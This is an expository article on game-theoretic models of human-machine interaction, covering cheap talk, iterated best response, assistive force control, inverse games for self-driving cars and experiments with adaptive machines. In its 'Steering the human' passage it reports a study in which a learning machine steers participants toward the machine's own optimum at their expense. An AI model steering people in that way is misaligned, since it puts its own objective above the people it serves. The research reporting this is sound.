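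*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the general form of this game. It shows that in equilibrium the informed player divides the range of θ into intervals and reveals only which interval θ is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

One round of the loop works as follows:

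1. The worker says "low" if θ is below a dividing point c, and "high" otherwise.
2. The robot's best response is to supply the middle of the interval she reports, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high".
3. She prefers whichever amount is closer to θ + b. The two are equally close when θ + b = c/2 + 1/4, so her new dividing point is c/2 + 1/4 − b.

The table starts from a worker who divides the range in half. Each row shows the average losses for b = 0.1 after the robot has responded to that row's dividing point.

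| Round | c when b = 0.1 | Robot's loss | Worker's loss | c when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.028 | 0.038 | below 0 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 | no dividing point |

When b is 0.1, the distance from c to 0.3 halves each round. Both players end up worse off than they started, which could not happen with a shared reward. In the first round, the worker lowers her loss from 0.031 to 0.026 by saying "high" more often. The robot then learns to discount the word, and her loss rises to 0.033.

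When b is 0.3, the dividing point leaves the interval in the third round. Even a worker with θ = 0 now says "high", so the message carries no information and the robot always supplies 0.5. In general, the fixed point is c = 1/2 − 2b, so two messages can carry information only if b is below 1/4.

The worker would do better if she could commit to dividing the range in half. Game theorists call a player who commits first the *leader* and the player who responds the *follower*. If the leader makes the best commitment given how the follower will respond, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In the heating game, once the robot has responded, the worker's average loss is always b² more than the robot's. As the leader, she would therefore want the robot to be as well informed as possible, which with two messages means c = 0.5. Iterated best response moves away from this point because it lets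 her change her choice after the robot has decided how to interpret her messages.

### How many messages survive

With more than two messages, each interval in equilibrium is 4b longer than the one below it, so N messages can carry information only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1 the limit is two messages, and at b = 0.01 it is seven.

In *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, Gordon (2011) studied iterated best response in the general version of this game. Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Gordon shows that a round of the loop can remove dividing points but never add any. For example, if the worker starts with three equal intervals and b = 0.1, the lowest interval shrinks until it disappears in the seventh round. The remaining dividing point then approaches 0.3. A designer should therefore start with more messages than are likely to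 survive.

Gordon uses the loop to choose among equilibria. An equilibrium passes his test if the loop returns to it after any small disturbance. When the informed player always wants more than the other would choose, only the equilibrium with the most intervals can pass, and it does except in borderline cases. Babbling fails at b = 0.1. Suppose workers with θ = 0 start saying "low" and the robot believes them. In the next round, everyone with θ below 0.15 says "low", and over later rounds the dividing point rises toward 0.3. When babbling is the only equilibrium, as at b = 0.3, the loop ends there wherever it starts.

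The most informative equilibrium isn't always stable. Suppose the worker wants more heat than the robot does when θ is low and less when θ is high. If the game is symmetric and the number of intervals has an upper limit, the stable equilibrium has one fewer interval than the maximum.

### A small conflict can ruin the outcome

In the heating game, a smaller b lets the players communicate better. But *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which agents with nearly the same goal still end up with the worst result. Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent earns that many points plus a bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4 points, or each gets 2 if they tie.

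If both agents choose 7, each earns 9. One agent can earn 10 by dropping to 6, and the other's best response is then 5. They keep undercutting each other by one, and after eight updates both choose 0 and earn 2 points each. This is the game's only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms would also converge to it. The same thing happens with the same bonus on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where the bonus is a tiny part of what each agent can earn.

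### When the robot's help changes what it measures

In physical tasks, two players often adjust to each other continuously. Suppose a hospital porter pushes a trolley with a motor. She pushes with force x and the motor adds force y:

x = θ + p·y  y = q·x

Here θ is how hard she would push without help, p is how much she changes her push for each unit of the motor's force, and q is how much force the motor applies for each unit of her push. Each rule is a best response if she loses points for departing from θ + p·y and the robot loses points for departing from q·x.

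Let θ be 6 newtons, p be 0.5 and q be 0.8. The human pushes harder when the motor does, perhaps because she is trying to keep up with the trolley. If the players update in turn, her force rises from 6 to 8.4, 9.36 and 9.74 newtons, approaching 10. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to 10 by pq = 0.4. In general, the force converges to θ/(1 − pq) if |pq| is below 1.

If pq is 1.2, each round increases the force by more than the last. If pq is −1.2, her force swings ever more widely around a fixed point. The designer can make the swings die out by moving her force only halfway to the best response each time, which changes the multiplier from −1.2 to −0.1. Half steps don't help when pq is 1.2, because the multiplier is still 1.1.

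A robot that ignores its own influence on her would measure a push of 10 newtons and conclude that θ is 10, which is two-thirds too high. If it responded by raising q to 1.2, her push would rise to 15 newtons and the robot would overestimate θ even more. If she instead pushes less when the motor helps, the robot underestimates θ. With p = −0.5 and q = 0.8, she pushes with about 4.3 newtons and the estimate is 29 percent too low.

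To correct the estimate, the robot has to subtract p·y from her push, so it needs to know p. It can learn p by changing q, but not from one steady pair of forces. At q = 0.8 she pushes with 10 newtons and the motor adds 8. At q = 0.4 she pushes with 7.5 newtons and the motor adds 3. Her force drops by 2.5 when the motor's drops by 5, so p is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 and θ is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6.

### Driving games with unknown costs

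Self-driving cars face the same problem on roads with human drivers. When a driver brakes near a merging car, she may be patient and letting it in, or she may be reacting because it has already started to move over. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2016 and Wilko Schwarting and colleagues in 2019 did early work on planning a car's movements as a game with human drivers.

Such games usually give each driver a cost, a weighted sum of things like delay, hard braking and closeness to other cars. The weights play the part of θ. Estimating them from how everyone moves is an *inverse game*. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) states it as the problem of finding the weights ω that make an observed trajectory ζ most likely:

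maximize P(ζ | ω), where the agents' strategies form a feedback Nash equilibrium under ω

"Feedback" means that each strategy responds to the current positions and speeds instead of following a fixed plan. A simple way to find the weights is to guess them, compute the equilibrium they imply, compare it with what the drivers did, and adjust the guess. In the trolley example with p and q known, this procedure would recover θ = 6, the only value that makes a push of 10 newtons an equilibrium.

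Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats everyone else's behavior as part of the environment. An inverse game accounts for how drivers react to each other, but it makes a stronger assumption, that the drivers are in equilibrium. That assumption fails if they have different ideas of who will yield. For example, a self-driving car might plan as a Stackelberg leader, moving over because it expects the human driver to brake. If she also plans as a leader, she keeps going because she expects the car to wait.

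*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) warns that controllers that assume perfect knowledge of others' objectives can perform poorly or unsafely when people deviate from the expected behavior. Its method instead updates a probability distribution over those objectives during the interaction. A merging car could, for example, use this distribution to be more cautious with a driver who will probably yield than with one who certainly will.

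*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) covers how to infer what each agent believes about the others' objectives. Suppose a driver brakes because she wrongly expects a courteous self-driving car to cut in. If the car used an inverse game that assumed she knew its costs, it would mistake her for an unusually cautious driver. If it can also estimate what she believes about its costs, it can consider that she braked because she misjudged it.

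### An exoskeleton that estimates effort

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, solved an inverse game repeatedly while a person and a robot moved together. Thirty people tracked a moving target by bending one wrist, strapped into an exoskeleton carrying a 1-kilogram load. In the model, the person minimizes her tracking error and her effort. The robot minimizes tracking error and a mixture of both players' efforts. A setting λ determines the mixture, from almost entirely the robot's effort at λ = 0 to almost entirely the person's at λ = 1.

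The robot estimated from the human's recent movements how much weight she placed on accuracy relative to effort. It then computed the equilibrium for the next short period, applied the first step of its own part, and repeated the calculation.

In the first experiment, ten participants switched between taking part and letting the robot do the work. The estimated weight rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they took part, and dropped quickly to a low value when they let the robot do the work. The other twenty tracked the target over several trials. About 74 percent of the variation in their estimated weights was between people, and the rest was between trials by the same person. They tracked more accurately and with less effort with assistance than without it.

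In the last experiment, the same twenty people worked with the robot at four values of λ. As λ rose, they exerted less torque, their accuracy hardly changed, and the estimated weight generally fell. If the estimate measured a fixed preference, changing λ would have changed their torque but not the estimated weight. The estimate therefore describes how someone behaves with a particular robot at a particular setting, so a designer can't use it as θ at another setting.

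Hafs and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium "apparent" because it depends on their model of the person. They consider the results compelling evidence that people adapt to a partner's strategy as game theory predicts. The experiments establish that people adapt, but the evidence that they play this particular equilibrium is weaker because the model tended to underestimate how much torque people applied.

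### Experiments with people and adaptive machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested which equilibrium people reach when a machine learns in different ways. They gave the players known costs, so that they could calculate every equilibrium in advance. Participants moved a cursor sideways to choose a number h, and the machine chose a number m. A bar on the screen displayed the participant's current cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. Participants couldn't see m. The costs were

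c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's best response is m = h, and the human's is h = m/3 − 2/15. This is the trolley example with different numbers. Since pq is 1/3, alternating best responses would converge to the Nash equilibrium at h = m = −0.2. The table gives the main possible outcomes and their costs, calculated from the two formulas.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
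|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, human leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Each of the three experiments used a different group of 20 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m in small steps that lowered its own cost. Chasnov and colleagues varied the machine's speed by comparing seven step sizes in 40-second trials. With the slowest machine, people's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium, and with the fastest they were close to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the human leads. A machine that responds instantly keeps m equal to h, so when the participant moves the cursor, the bar shows the combined effect of her move and the machine's response. She can then find the best point on the line m =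 h by watching the bar, without knowing that she is leading.

The slowest machine didn't adapt but held m at −0.2, its Nash action, so that condition tests only whether people can find their best response to a constant. A follow-up with 30 people, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), used a slow machine that did adapt and also found play close to Nash. At an intermediate speed, the machine's cost fell almost to its minimum. A designer could therefore favor the machine just by choosing how fast it learns.

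The second experiment used iterated best response between a machine and a human participant. The machine used rules of the form m = L·h + a constant. In each round, it tried two rules that differed only in the constant and compared the participant's choices to estimate how she reacted to a change in m. It then adopted the slope L that would be best if she kept reacting that way. She adapted to the new rule, and the machine estimated her reactions again.

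The formulas predict that L starts at 1 and moves to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30, approaching 1.35. At 1.35, each player correctly predicts how the other reacts and does the best it can given that prediction, which economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. After ten rounds, the slopes had shifted significantly toward the predicted values, but people's actions had not. The shift favored the participants. At the predicted end point, the machine's cost is more than twice what it was at the start, even though each update was its best response to what it had just learned.

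**Steering the human.** In the third experiment, the machine tried pairs of rules with different slopes, measured its own cost under each, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. Play moved to the machine's optimum, h = m = 0. The predicted rule is m = 5h/11. Under that rule, the participant minimizes her own cost by choosing h = 0, which leads to the machine's optimum. Game theorists call this a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, because the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of to a single action.

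The machine never estimated the participant's cost function. Its final cost did not differ significantly from the minimum, although its slopes still differed significantly from the predicted 5/11. At the machine's optimum, the participant's cost is 20 percent higher than when she leads, but lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to limit such algorithms when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

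With 20 people per experiment, a result that doesn't differ significantly from a prediction is only moderate evidence for that prediction. The task was also unusually favorable to the theory, because participants could see their exact cost at every moment and had nothing else to attend to. Still, the experiments are good evidence that the same task can lead to very different outcomes depending on how the machine learns.

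### The same technique in the human's service

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, used a similar technique to help the participant. Both players now had the same cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but only the human could see it. The machine kept a guess about the best pair of actions and improved it in two steps:

1. It held m at its current guess while the participant found her best h, which became the new guess for h.
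2. It then moved m one for one with her hand. She could now improve m by moving, though this took h away from its best value. The m she settled on became the next guess.

Suppose the guess for h is already right and the guess for m is 0.6, while the best value of m is 0. In the second step, she moves until h is −0.3 and m is 0.3. The machine therefore halves its error in each round without ever seeing the cost.

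Isa and colleagues tested the method with 80 people in this version and 60 in versions where one or both players controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses consistently converged to the optimum over ten rounds. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine also learned by changing how its action depended on the participant's, but it used its own cost to guide those changes, while the machine in Isa and colleagues' study used the participant's movements.

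The experimenters set the participants' goal, so they could check that the machine had found it. Isa and colleagues point out that in most human-robot interaction the person's cost is unknown, so there would be no baseline to compare the result with.
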